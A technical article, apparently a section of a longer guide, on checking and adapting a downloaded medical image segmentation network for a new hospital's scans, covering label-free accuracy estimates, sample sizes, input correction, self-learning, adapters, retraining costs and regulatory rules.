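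A hospital that downloads one finished network has no others to compare it with. Baek and colleagues found that copies saved at different stages of one training run can be used instead, with errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets, but the developer would have to release those copies. Networks trained on the same data may also have learned the same shortcut, such as relying on one laboratory's stain, and would then give the same wrong answers.

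**Invariance on the new images.** Effective invariance, a measure from Deng and colleagues that combines stable predictions with confidence, varies between datasets as well as between models. When Deng and colleagues tested six networks on many corrupted versions of ImageNet, each network was more accurate on the versions where its predictions were more invariant to rotation or to the removal of colour, with correlations above 0.9. An analyst could therefore fit a line to invariance and accuracy on altered old images, then use it to estimate accuracy on the new images from the invariance measured there.

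Deng and colleagues report correlations for this relation but not the errors of estimates made from it, and every dataset in that test was a simulated corruption. Garg and colleagues show the risk of relying on a fitted line. They fitted one for a related method, using altered images of familiar kinds of living things, and then applied it to unfamiliar kinds. The fit reduced that method's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but the threshold method, which needs no fit, had an error of 10.2 points.

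Augmentation can also weaken the link between invariance and accuracy. Among networks of one design, those trained with strong augmentation followed the general trend on two datasets but departed from it on a set of especially difficult photographs. Deng and colleagues also warn that networks with built-in rotation invariance may not fit the trend. A network trained to ignore rotation can give stable predictions under rotation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy on the new source, much like a model that always gives the same answer. Measuring invariance to a transformation that the developer did not use in training would be safer.

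Stability can also help to sort individual cases. Scher and Trügler suggest that an insurer using a model to reject applicants could calculate, for each decision, the chance that a plausible error in the data would reverse it. A person would then reassess the decisions with a high chance of reversal.

### Estimating the quality of an outline

*Reverse Classification Accuracy* (Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues, 2017) estimates the Dice score of each predicted outline separately. To do this, the hospital needs a reference set of scans with expert masks, which may be the original training data.

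1. The network outlines the new scan.
2. The analyst treats this outline as correct and builds a second segmentation model from this one scan and its outline.
3. The second model outlines every scan in the reference set.
4. The analyst compares these outlines with the expert masks. The highest Dice score is the estimate for the new scan.

If the network has labeled the liver as the heart, the second model will segment the liver and score badly on every reference heart. The method uses the highest score because a model built from a single patient works only on similar patients.

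Valindria and colleagues tested this on whole-body MR scans of 35 healthy volunteers, with 15 organs and bones per person. The best second model was an image-alignment program, which bends the new scan to fit each reference scan and carries the outline along. For outlines drawn by a neural network, the estimated Dice score was off by an average of 0.05, or 0.07 excluding structures the network missed completely. The method also caught most failures of a deliberately weakened segmentation program. The exception was the bladder, probably because it is so bright in one type of scan that the second model could find it even from a poor outline.

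All the volunteers came from the same study, so these results do not show how the method performs on a new scanner. Unfamiliar contrast could make the second model fail even when the network's outline is good. The estimate also follows the reference set's labelling rule, not the new hospital's. It covers only some kinds of error. In a test with a less accurate second model, estimates of the largest distance between the predicted and true outlines had a correlation of only 0.19 with the real values.

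Newer versions replace the second model with a general segmentation network that takes an example scan and its mask as part of its input, so nobody has to train or align anything for each case. *ConfIC-RCA* (2025) uses two such networks, UniverSeg and SAM 2. *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data* (2025) also builds on UniverSeg and reports accurate estimates on six medical datasets covering five types of imaging.

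Analysts can also use confidence for segmentation if they treat each class separately. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares several methods on heart scans. Under synthetic shifts, estimates of the Dice score were off by an average of 6.5 points out of 100 with one confidence threshold for all classes, and by 3.6 with a threshold for each class. The 3.6 average had a spread of 4.2, so some estimates were probably much further off. Under natural shifts, correcting the confidence of each class separately reduced the error of another method from 13.8 points to 3.4. Most pixels in a heart scan are easy background, which probably dominates any correction that treats all classes together.

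A confidence score can also pick out scans for an expert to check. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) gradually raises the certainty required to count a pixel as part of the structure and measures how fast the predicted volume shrinks. If it shrinks quickly, the network was unsure about much of the outline. This confidence score correlated strongly with the Dice score.

Such signals weaken when the images get worse. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), mild noise and blur cut the Dice score from 0.76 to 0.52, and strong degradation cut it to 0.19. The measure of how well uncertainty separated wrong pixels from right ones, for which 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.77 to 0.65 under the mild shift and 0.66 under the strong one. The paper describes the fall under the strong shift as only 14%, but measured from chance level it is about 40%.

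An estimate with an error of three to five points is accurate enough to detect a large drop, such as the fall in the right ventricle score from 0.90 to 0.68 on the French hearts, but not to determine whether a network that seems to score 0.87 really exceeds 0.85.

### A sensitivity curve on the new source's own scans

If the hospital has expert masks for even ten of its own scans, it can test premise 3 of the argument for reuse directly by redrawing the sensitivity curve on those scans. The table gives illustrative mean Dice scores under rotation.

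| Rotation (degrees) | −30 | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scans | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| New scans | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The new scans score 0.88 unaltered, but the score peaks when they are rotated by +10 degrees. Like the off-centre peaks in the cerebellum maps, this shows that the scans are tilted, here by 10 degrees in the other direction. A test on the unaltered scans alone would miss the tilt. The tilt means the network tolerates only 10 more degrees in that direction, instead of 20, before its score falls below the required 0.85. Rotating every scan by +10 degrees before use would restore the full 20 degrees.

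If the new curve peaks at zero but falls faster, the tolerance measured on the old scans does not apply to the new ones, and premise 3 is false. If the curve is flat at 0.80, no rotation will help, and the cause must be something else, perhaps contrast, anatomy or labelling. The hospital's own experts draw the masks, so the curve also reflects any difference in labelling, which premise 4 covers.

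A curve plotted without labels cannot show what correction a tilted scan needs. Without an expert mask, the analyst compares the model's outline on the rotated scan with its outline on the unrotated one. At zero rotation these are the same outline, so they agree perfectly however badly the scan is tilted.

Finding the position of the peak takes fewer scans than measuring the level of performance, because each patient is compared only with themselves. Suppose Dice scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.08, but the change caused by a given rotation has a standard deviation of only 0.02. With ten scans, the standard error is 0.025 for the mean score and 0.006 for the mean change. After choosing a correction, the analyst should measure the score on different scans, because the best of many settings tends to score slightly too high on the scans used to choose it.

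### How many labelled scans are enough

Suppose the hospital requires a mean Dice score of 0.85. Its experts outline a random sample of 50 scans, on which the network scores 0.87 on average with a standard deviation of 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for the mean over all such patients is

m ± t · s / √n

where m is the observed mean, s the standard deviation and n the number of scans. The factor t is about 2.01 for 50 scans and 1.97 for 200.

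| Scans | Standard error | 95% interval | Entirely above 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0113 | 0.847 to 0.893 | No |
| 200 | 0.0057 | 0.859 to 0.881 | Yes |

With 50 scans, the true mean could still be slightly below the requirement, but if 200 scans gave the same mean and spread, the hospital could be reasonably sure that the true mean was above it. Outlining 200 scans takes about 67 hours at 20 minutes per patient. The sample is also larger than the set of 80 outlined subjects that Bai and colleagues used to retrain their network for one outside collection.

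The number of scans required depends mostly on the margin between the observed mean and 0.85. If the observed mean had been 0.91, the 50 scans would have been enough. The hospital should fix the sample size in advance, because adding scans until the interval is above 0.85 makes a false pass more likely.

The sample must also be random. *Domain Adaptation for MRI Organ Segmentation using Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2018) uses estimated Dice scores to choose which scans from a new source experts should outline for further training. This is a sensible way to choose training scans or look for failures, but the mean score on scans chosen because they look bad is a poor estimate of the model's performance on the average patient.

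Even when the overall mean is convincing, the network can do badly on one group of patients, and the sample may include too few of them to tell. If 10 of the 200 patients have abnormally thick heart walls and their scores average 0.80 with the usual spread, the interval for their group runs from about 0.74 to 0.86, which is too wide to judge how well the network does on them. A hospital that treats many such patients should therefore sample them separately, and include enough of them to get a narrower interval.

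Rare failures need to be counted separately. If none of 50 scans has a useless outline, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after n scans without a failure is roughly 3/n. With no failures in 200 scans, the limit is 1.5%. A hospital that can accept only one failure in a thousand would need about 3,000 scans without a failure to show that the model meets that standard. Having a person look at every outline, or at least at those with low confidence, is more realistic.

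### Recurring local validation

In medicine, external validation means testing a model on data from a source that did not supply the training data, and developers often do it once. Youssef and colleagues proposed in 2023 to replace it with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before use and regularly while using it. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* reports growing calls for such tests, since success on one outside dataset does not guarantee success elsewhere. *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* describes any validation as a snapshot that goes out of date as patients, clinical practice and equipment change.

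Others object to dropping external validation. *From bedside to bench* calls it essential for any tool intended for use beyond its original setting, because it shows how stable the relation between inputs and outcomes is across populations and health systems. The paper agrees that researchers must repeat validation but warns that testing after deployment has its own problems. For example, an expert who has already seen the network's outline may draw a similar one, which inflates the score. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* adds that only a test under a real shift, such as a different make of scanner or different patients, can support a claim that a model generalises. Small hospitals also have trouble collecting enough cases. One that scans 60 heart patients a year would need more than three years to collect 200, and its scanner might change in the meantime.

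A local test is better evidence of whether this hospital can use the network now, while external tests help the hospital decide which network is worth testing. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* similarly matches the evidence to the intended use. For use within one institution, it recommends testing on past data and then on more recent local data. A silent trial can follow, in which the model runs on current patients but nobody acts on its output. External validation is particularly important when the model is meant for other institutions. A silent trial also keeps experts from seeing the network's outlines before they draw their own.

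*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing incoming data for a shift, and testing the model's performance only if the shift is statistically significant. This saves expert time, but it would never catch a change in labelling rules, and it could miss a new scanner fault that affects only a few patients. A hospital that adopts the scheme should have experts outline a few random scans at fixed intervals, even when the test finds no shift.

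## Choosing between use as is, data preparation, adaptation and retraining

Once the hospital has tested the network on its own scans, it has to decide whether to use it unchanged, prepare the scans, adapt part of the network or retrain it. It can do this in five steps:

1. **State the requirement.** The hospital sets the lowest acceptable performance before it sees any results, so that the results cannot influence the choice. It might ask for a mean Dice score of 0.85 for each structure and useless outlines in at most 1% of patients. Doctors use the outlines to calculate volumes, so it should also limit the error in volume.
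2. **List the expected differences.** Technicians can look up the orientation, pixel size, slice thickness and field strength of the new scans. Doctors know how the patients differ, and the experts who draw outlines can compare their rules with the developer's.
3. **Compare the list with the tolerated ranges.** If the network tolerates rotations up to 20 degrees and the new scans differ by 90, the hospital knows that it must deal with the orientation before anyone draws an outline. Differences that no transformation can imitate have to wait for the next step.
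4. **Check on data from the new source.** Experts outline a random sample of scans. The analyst calculates the confidence interval for the mean score and redraws the sensitivity curves.
5. **Take the cheapest remedy that meets the requirement.** The analyst then repeats the check on scans that played no part in choosing or fitting the remedy. If no remedy passes, the experts carry on drawing by hand.

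The curves from step 4 help to narrow down the remedy.

| Pattern on the new scans | Remedy to try first | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The score meets the requirement and stays high over the expected range | Use as is | Labelled scans for the check |
| All scans peak at the same off-centre value | Correct the input | A few labelled scans to find the peak |
| Brightness, noise or internal signals have different statistics | Update the normalisation, then try self-learning | Unlabelled scans |
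| The peak is narrow and the scans are scattered around it | Retrain with wider augmentation | The original labelled training data |
| The score is low at every setting | Retrain on new labelled data | Many labelled scans |

A low score at every setting can have a simple cause. Ankenbrand and colleagues first ran the UK Biobank network on scans with the wrong axis order, which changing only the brightness would not have fixed. The analyst should therefore test orientation and image size before anyone pays for new labels. An expert should also look at the outlines, because neat outlines that always end at a slightly different border suggest a different labelling rule. Several problems can occur together, so it makes sense to fix the easiest one and then redraw the curves.

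### Correcting the input

When scans share an off-centre peak, the remedy is to apply one correction, such as a rotation of +10 degrees, to every scan. This leaves the network's weights unchanged, so a fix for one source does not risk damaging performance on another. Ankenbrand and colleagues recommended this remedy for the UK Biobank network but recommended retraining their own heart model.

Correcting the input usually takes little effort, but *Cardiac function assessment with deep-learning-based automatic segmentation* contains a counterexample. The researchers scanned the hearts of 35 people using a new method that takes four to five minutes and lets the patient breathe freely. They trained one network on volumes rotated to the standard view of the heart and another on the original volumes. The table gives the Dice scores.

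| Orientation in training | Orientation in the test | Left ventricle | Heart muscle | Right ventricle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Standard view | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Standard view | Original | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Original | Original | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

If each structure must reach a Dice score of 0.85, the mismatched network fails only on the heart muscle. But its average error in right ventricular volume was 11.4%, compared with 4.5% on rotated volumes and 5.0% for the network trained in the original orientation. A hospital that looked only at Dice scores would have accepted the right ventricle segmentation without noticing the larger volume error.

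Both remedies work, so the choice depends on how much time and effort each takes. The researchers took the rotation angles from a second, conventional scan. That scan takes about ten minutes per patient, and the new technique is meant to make it unnecessary. Retraining took about five hours of computing and required no new outlines, because the researchers could rotate the existing masks back to the original orientation. In this case, retraining once takes less work than correcting every scan. Software that found the heart's axes automatically could make correcting the scans the easier option.

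### Updating the normalisation and learning from unlabelled scans

A new scanner may change noise and contrast in ways that no simple correction can undo. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal a to

γ · (a − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the signal in the training data, and γ and β are learned weights. Suppose a signal had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and the new scanner's noise raises these to 14 and 4. With γ = 1 and β = 0, a signal of 18 becomes (18 − 10)/2 = 4, a value that later layers rarely received in training. If the analyst replaces μ and σ with the values from the new scans, the result is (18 − 14)/4 = 1.

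This update needs no labels or training, but it can remove real differences between patients. For example, some signals may respond strongly to enlarged hearts. In a clinic where most patients have enlarged hearts, the mean of these signals is higher, and the update subtracts part of the information about heart enlargement.

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, compared this update with self-learning, in which a model trains on its own predictions for unlabelled images:

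1. The model predicts a class for each new image.
2. Training treats these predictions as correct labels and makes them more probable. In most of the experiments, it changes only γ and β.
3. The updated model makes new predictions, and the process repeats. Frequent updates worked best.

Some of the predicted labels are wrong, and the usual loss, −log p, gives a wrong label a great deal of weight. If the model assigns the label a probability of only 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Rusak and colleagues therefore use a loss that cannot exceed 1/q:

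(1 − p^q) / q

With q = 0.8, the same label produces a loss of 1.2.

The training settings were chosen using four kinds of corruption, and the method was tested on the 15 others in ImageNet-C. The table gives errors relative to those of AlexNet, an early network that scores 100 on this scale.

| Network | Unchanged | Updated normalisation | Self-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 50.5 |
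| ResNeXt-101 | 66.6 | 56.8 | 43.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on 3.5 billion images | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.9 |

Updating the normalisation helped the two ordinary networks but not the one trained on a huge collection of images. Self-learning helped all three.

Self-learning also works on top of augmentation. Training ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered its error from 76.7 to 53.6, and adapting it with self-learning then lowered the error to 41.7. Self-learning alone lowered it to 50.5, slightly better than augmentation alone. A developer who cannot predict how a new scanner will change the images can therefore augment broadly, and the hospital can still adapt the network later.

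The type of network affects how much self-learning helps. On small corrupted photographs, self-learning cut the error of a network with batch normalisation from 25.8% to 13.1%. The error of a version with group normalisation, which stores no statistics from the training data, fell only from 18.6% to 18.0%. Changing all the weights worked better than changing a few for a vision transformer, but Rusak and colleagues advise against changing them all in large convolutional networks.

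Self-learning cannot fix a model whose predictions are mostly wrong. Rusak and colleagues tried it with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because this type of network misclassifies them. Accuracy rose from 0% to 0.13%, about the level of guessing. Similarly, a network that outlines the liver instead of the heart would become more confident in that mistake. The hospital should use self-learning only if the network already does reasonably well on most of the new scans. It also needs fresh labelled scans for the final check, because training on predictions raises the model's confidence whether or not they are right. A confidence threshold calculated before adaptation therefore no longer gives a valid estimate of accuracy.

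All these results come from classifying photographs. Models that segment medical scans may be harder to adapt. In the comparison with SynthSeg, for instance, a method that adapts a small part of the network reached a Dice score of only 0.46 on CT.

### Adding an adapter to a frozen network

If a network is sensitive to one known transformation, a developer can leave its weights alone and train a small extra network, called an adapter, to correct its internal features. Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, did this with adapters that have a single hidden layer. Let F(x) be the frozen network's features for an image x, let x′ be a transformed version of the image, and let E be the adapter. With one transformed version per image, training minimises the average of

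½‖E(F(x)) − F(x)‖² + ½‖E(F(x′)) − F(x)‖²

The first term keeps the features of unaltered images unchanged, and the second moves the features of the transformed image towards those of the original. Without the fixed target F(x), the adapter could become invariant by giving every image the same features. The training needs no labels.

Eikenberry and colleagues tested the adapters on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They used features from DINO and SwAV, two networks trained without labels, and trained a classifier on unaltered images only. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

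| Frozen network | Transformation | Transformed images, no adapter | Transformed images, adapter | Unaltered images, no adapter | Unaltered images, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Noise | 58.2 | 86.2 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| DINO | Rotation by any angle | 71.2 | 94.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| SwAV | Noise | 40.8 | 72.8 | 94.2 | 93.6 |
| SwAV | Rotation by any angle | 50.4 | 80.8 | 94.2 | 93.2 |

The adapters recovered most of the lost accuracy on DINO, and a little over half on SwAV under noise. DINO was already almost insensitive to crops, and the adapter added only 0.3 points there.

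The same training method failed on a ResNet-50 that had learned from labelled images. Accuracy on unaltered images fell to about 50%, so the adapter damaged features it was supposed to preserve. Eikenberry and colleagues attribute this to "collisions", in which the features of a transformed image lie closer to those of an unaltered image from another class than to those of any unaltered image from its own class. The adapter then has to move some features while leaving nearly identical ones in place. A developer can measure the collision rate before training an adapter, but this requires labels. A second training method, which does not tie the features to fixed targets, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on rotated images from 48.6% to 70.1%.

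A developer with only one task can take the simpler option of training the final classifier on transformed images. Eikenberry and colleagues agree that this can produce an invariant classifier. An adapter has the advantage of making the features usable for any later task, such as classification or image matching. Eikenberry and colleagues don't report an accuracy comparison of the two options, so the table does not show that an adapter is better for a single task.

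For the hospital, an adapter might help with noise but not with rotation. A segmentation mask has to rotate with the scan, but features that are the same at every angle contain no information about the scan's angle. Many segmentation networks pass fine detail around their deepest layer, so an adapter at that layer would correct only part of the signal. Eikenberry and colleagues note that training an adapter on several transformations separately does not generally prepare it for images that combine them. If the new scans are both noisy and blurred, the adapter should therefore be trained on images with both problems.

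### Retraining with wider augmentation or new labels

Wider augmentation suits a network that performs well under its best conditions but receives scans that vary too widely around them. Suppose the network tolerates 10 degrees of tilt in either direction, but the hospital's patients lie at anything from −30 to +30 degrees, so no single correction fits them all. The developer can retrain with rotations up to about 35 degrees, which requires the original scans and masks but no new outlines. A hospital that has downloaded only the finished network cannot do this alone, but it can correct each scan separately if it can measure the tilt automatically. SynthSeg is an extreme example of broad augmentation for changes in MR contrast.

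When the score is low at every setting, the network probably needs labelled examples from the new source. The 2025 heart study contains such a case. Fifteen healthy volunteers had scans at 1.5 tesla without a contrast agent, and the other 20 participants, half of them with heart failure, had scans at 3 tesla after a contrast injection. The table gives Dice scores for the left ventricle, the heart muscle and the right ventricle, in that order.

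| Trained on | Tested at 1.5 tesla | Tested at 3 tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 tesla | 0.94, 0.83, 0.92 | 0.62, 0.49, 0.59 |
| 3 tesla | 0.67, 0.43, 0.24 | 0.94, 0.87, 0.92 |
| Both | 0.94, 0.84, 0.92 | 0.94, 0.87, 0.92 |

The networks trained on one group failed badly on the other. Training on both eliminated this failure, even though each combined training set contained only 9 people scanned at 1.5 tesla and 12 at 3 tesla. The combined network was no better on either scanner than a network trained for that scanner alone, so a hospital that uses only one scanner gains no accuracy from mixing the data. A hospital that uses both can run one network instead of two. The researchers did not try updated normalisation or self-learning, so the results do not show that only new labels could have helped.

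They also reduced the manual work of labelling. Radiologists outlined about 28% of the slices by hand, and software extended these outlines to the rest. Fewer than 5% of the slices then needed correction.

Retraining can even make a network trained on one species work on another. Kollmann, Lohr and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiac function in a large animal model of myocardial infarction*, needed to outline pig hearts in images from a 7-tesla scanner, which is much stronger than ordinary hospital scanners. They had scanned 11 pigs up to four times each, and seven of the pigs had suffered a heart attack. A commercial program for human hearts drew outlines on fewer than half of the images, and fewer than half of those outlines were correct.

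Kollmann and colleagues fine-tuned a network for human hearts that Ankenbrand and colleagues had published. They first trained only the final layers and kept the version that scored best on validation images. They then trained all the weights at a tenth of the earlier maximum learning rate. This order lets the final layers adjust to the new images before training changes the features learned from human hearts. The training set had 560 images from six pigs, and the validation set had 212 images from two other pigs. For augmentation, they used flips, quarter turns, zoom, and changes of brightness and contrast.

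On 288 images from the remaining three pigs, the network's Dice scores against the first human observer were 0.88 for the left ventricle and 0.84 for its muscle. A second observer's scores against the first were 0.86 and 0.82, so the network matched the first observer about as well as another person did. Kollmann and colleagues do not report how the network scored before retraining, so it is unclear how much the retraining helped, or whether rescaling the images would have been enough.

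The retrained network also drew no outline on 8% of the images that needed one. Of these failures, 42% came from a single scan of the smallest pig, whose heart the operators could not image in the usual orientation. The network's narrow tolerance for orientation, rather than a shortage of pig hearts in the training data, seems to have caused many of the failures. Training with a wider range of rotations might help, since quarter turns do not prepare a network for an oblique view.

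### When retraining pays

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of retraining and the cost of errors into one total. If each retraining costs c, each error costs e, and the model makes N predictions a month, the total over T months is

C = c · r + e · N · (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T)

where r is the number of retrainings and pₜ is the error rate in month t. The balance depends on the ratio

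α = c / (eN)

A single retraining pays for itself if it lowers the monthly error rates by more than α in total.

Suppose retraining costs 40,000, each error costs 50, and the model makes 1,000 predictions a month. Over a year, each percentage point of error costs 0.01 × 12,000 × 50 = 6,000, so retraining breaks even if it cuts the error by about 6.7 percentage points. If retraining would cut the error from 6% to 3%, it would save 18,000, and the owner should keep the current model. If it would cut the error from 14% to 3%, it would save 66,000, and the owner should retrain. If the model will be used for only six months, the break-even reduction doubles to about 13.3 points.

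Data preparation and adaptation are cheaper than retraining, so they belong in the comparison along with retraining and using the model as is. The following table uses invented costs and error rates for the model with 14% error.

| Remedy | One-off cost | Error rate | Cost of errors in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use as is | 0 | 14% | 84,000 | 84,000 |
| Correct the input | 2,000 | 8% | 48,000 | 50,000 |
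| Self-learning | 6,000 | 6% | 36,000 | 42,000 |
| Retrain | 40,000 | 3% | 18,000 | 58,000 |

Retraining costs less than using the model as it is, but self-learning costs even less. Over two years, retraining becomes the cheapest, at 76,000 against 78,000. The hospital's error-rate requirement takes priority over these totals. If it accepts an error rate of at most 5%, only retraining qualifies, whatever the period.

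Data can also change gradually after deployment. Regol and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the cheapest schedule:

r ≤ T − √(α / L)

L is the most that one more month of data can change a model's error rate. If the limit on the number of retrainings is below 1, the owner should not retrain at all. With α = 0.8 and 12 months, the limit is below 1 when L is below about 0.7 percentage points. This limit is conservative, because retraining in this example cannot be worthwhile unless L is at least 0.8/42, or about 1.9 points. A model retrained in month t can lower the error rate by at most tL in each of the remaining 13 − t months, and t(13 − t) is never more than 42.

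To decide month by month, Regol and colleagues forecast the error rates:

1. Collect the error rates of earlier models on data from the month of their training and from later months.
2. Fit a simple linear model that predicts an error rate from the month of training, the month of use, the gap between them and a summary of how the data have shifted.
3. Use the forecasts and their uncertainty to estimate the range of future costs with and without retraining now.
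4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining. Using a high percentile guards against decisions that look good only on average.

They tested the method on five real datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs, and two artificial ones. They claim in the abstract that it beat the alternatives on all seven, but in their results it did so on only six. On flight delays, CARA, an earlier cost-based method, had a slightly lower total cost (2.275 against 2.287). The gain was largest on wildlife photographs, where the forecasting method had a cost of 3.05 and the next best method 3.74. With perfect knowledge of the future, the cost would have been 2.50. On a dataset of fake reviews, the lead over CARA was negligible.

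The electricity data show why a distribution-shift alarm is a poor trigger for retraining. A standard shift detector triggered one retraining on average, regardless of the retraining cost. When that cost was high (α = 0.9), the best possible schedule never retrained, and the forecasting method retrained 0.1 times on average. When it was low (α = 0.1), the best schedule retrained 5.6 times and the forecasting method 2.5 times. The forecasting method therefore responded to the cost, but still retrained too rarely when the cost was low.

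A hospital that has just downloaded a network has no series of earlier models to forecast from, and a change of scanner is sudden. The hospital can use the simple calculation with error rates measured on its own scans. Forecasting becomes useful after several rounds of monitoring and retraining.

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes a rule for cases where the owner is unsure whether the data have changed at all:

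retrain if P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

The churn cost is the cost of an unnecessary retraining, including the risk that the new model is worse. The bias cost is the loss from keeping an outdated model. In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and outdated forecasts cost $500 a day, so retraining is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. If it would stay outdated for ten days, the bias cost is $5,000, and a 20% probability of a shift is enough to justify retraining.

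If retraining costs the same with or without a shift and removes the whole loss, the rule follows from comparing expected costs. Retraining costs c, and keeping the model has an expected cost of P(shift) times the loss. In the earlier example, c is 40,000 and a shift that raises the error from 3% to 14% causes a loss of 66,000, so the owner should retrain if the probability of that shift exceeds 40,000 / 66,000, or 61%. A shift that raises the error only to 6% causes a loss of 18,000, which is less than the cost of retraining, so the owner should keep the model even if the shift is certain. Both answers agree with the calculation from Regol and colleagues.

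Katz offers no experiments, and the difficult part is estimating the probability that a shift is harmful. The p-value from a shift test is not the probability of a shift, and many real shifts do no harm. A hospital with a new scanner already knows that its data have changed, but not how much performance it has lost, which labelled scans can show. Suppose the shift has a 50% chance of being harmful. Keeping the model then has an expected cost of 33,000, less than the 40,000 for retraining. With a perfect test, the owner would retrain only if necessary, at an expected cost of 20,000. The test is worth up to the difference of 13,000, which would pay for many hours of expert drawing.

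### Rules for changing medical software

Retraining a medical product also involves regulatory work. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) current guidance on planned changes to AI software is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a manufacturer with such a plan can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, reports that the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. The guidance addresses manufacturers, so a manufacturer's plan may not cover a product that a hospital retrains itself. The European Union's AI Act, as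 adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A hospital that makes such a change itself takes on the legal duties of a provider.
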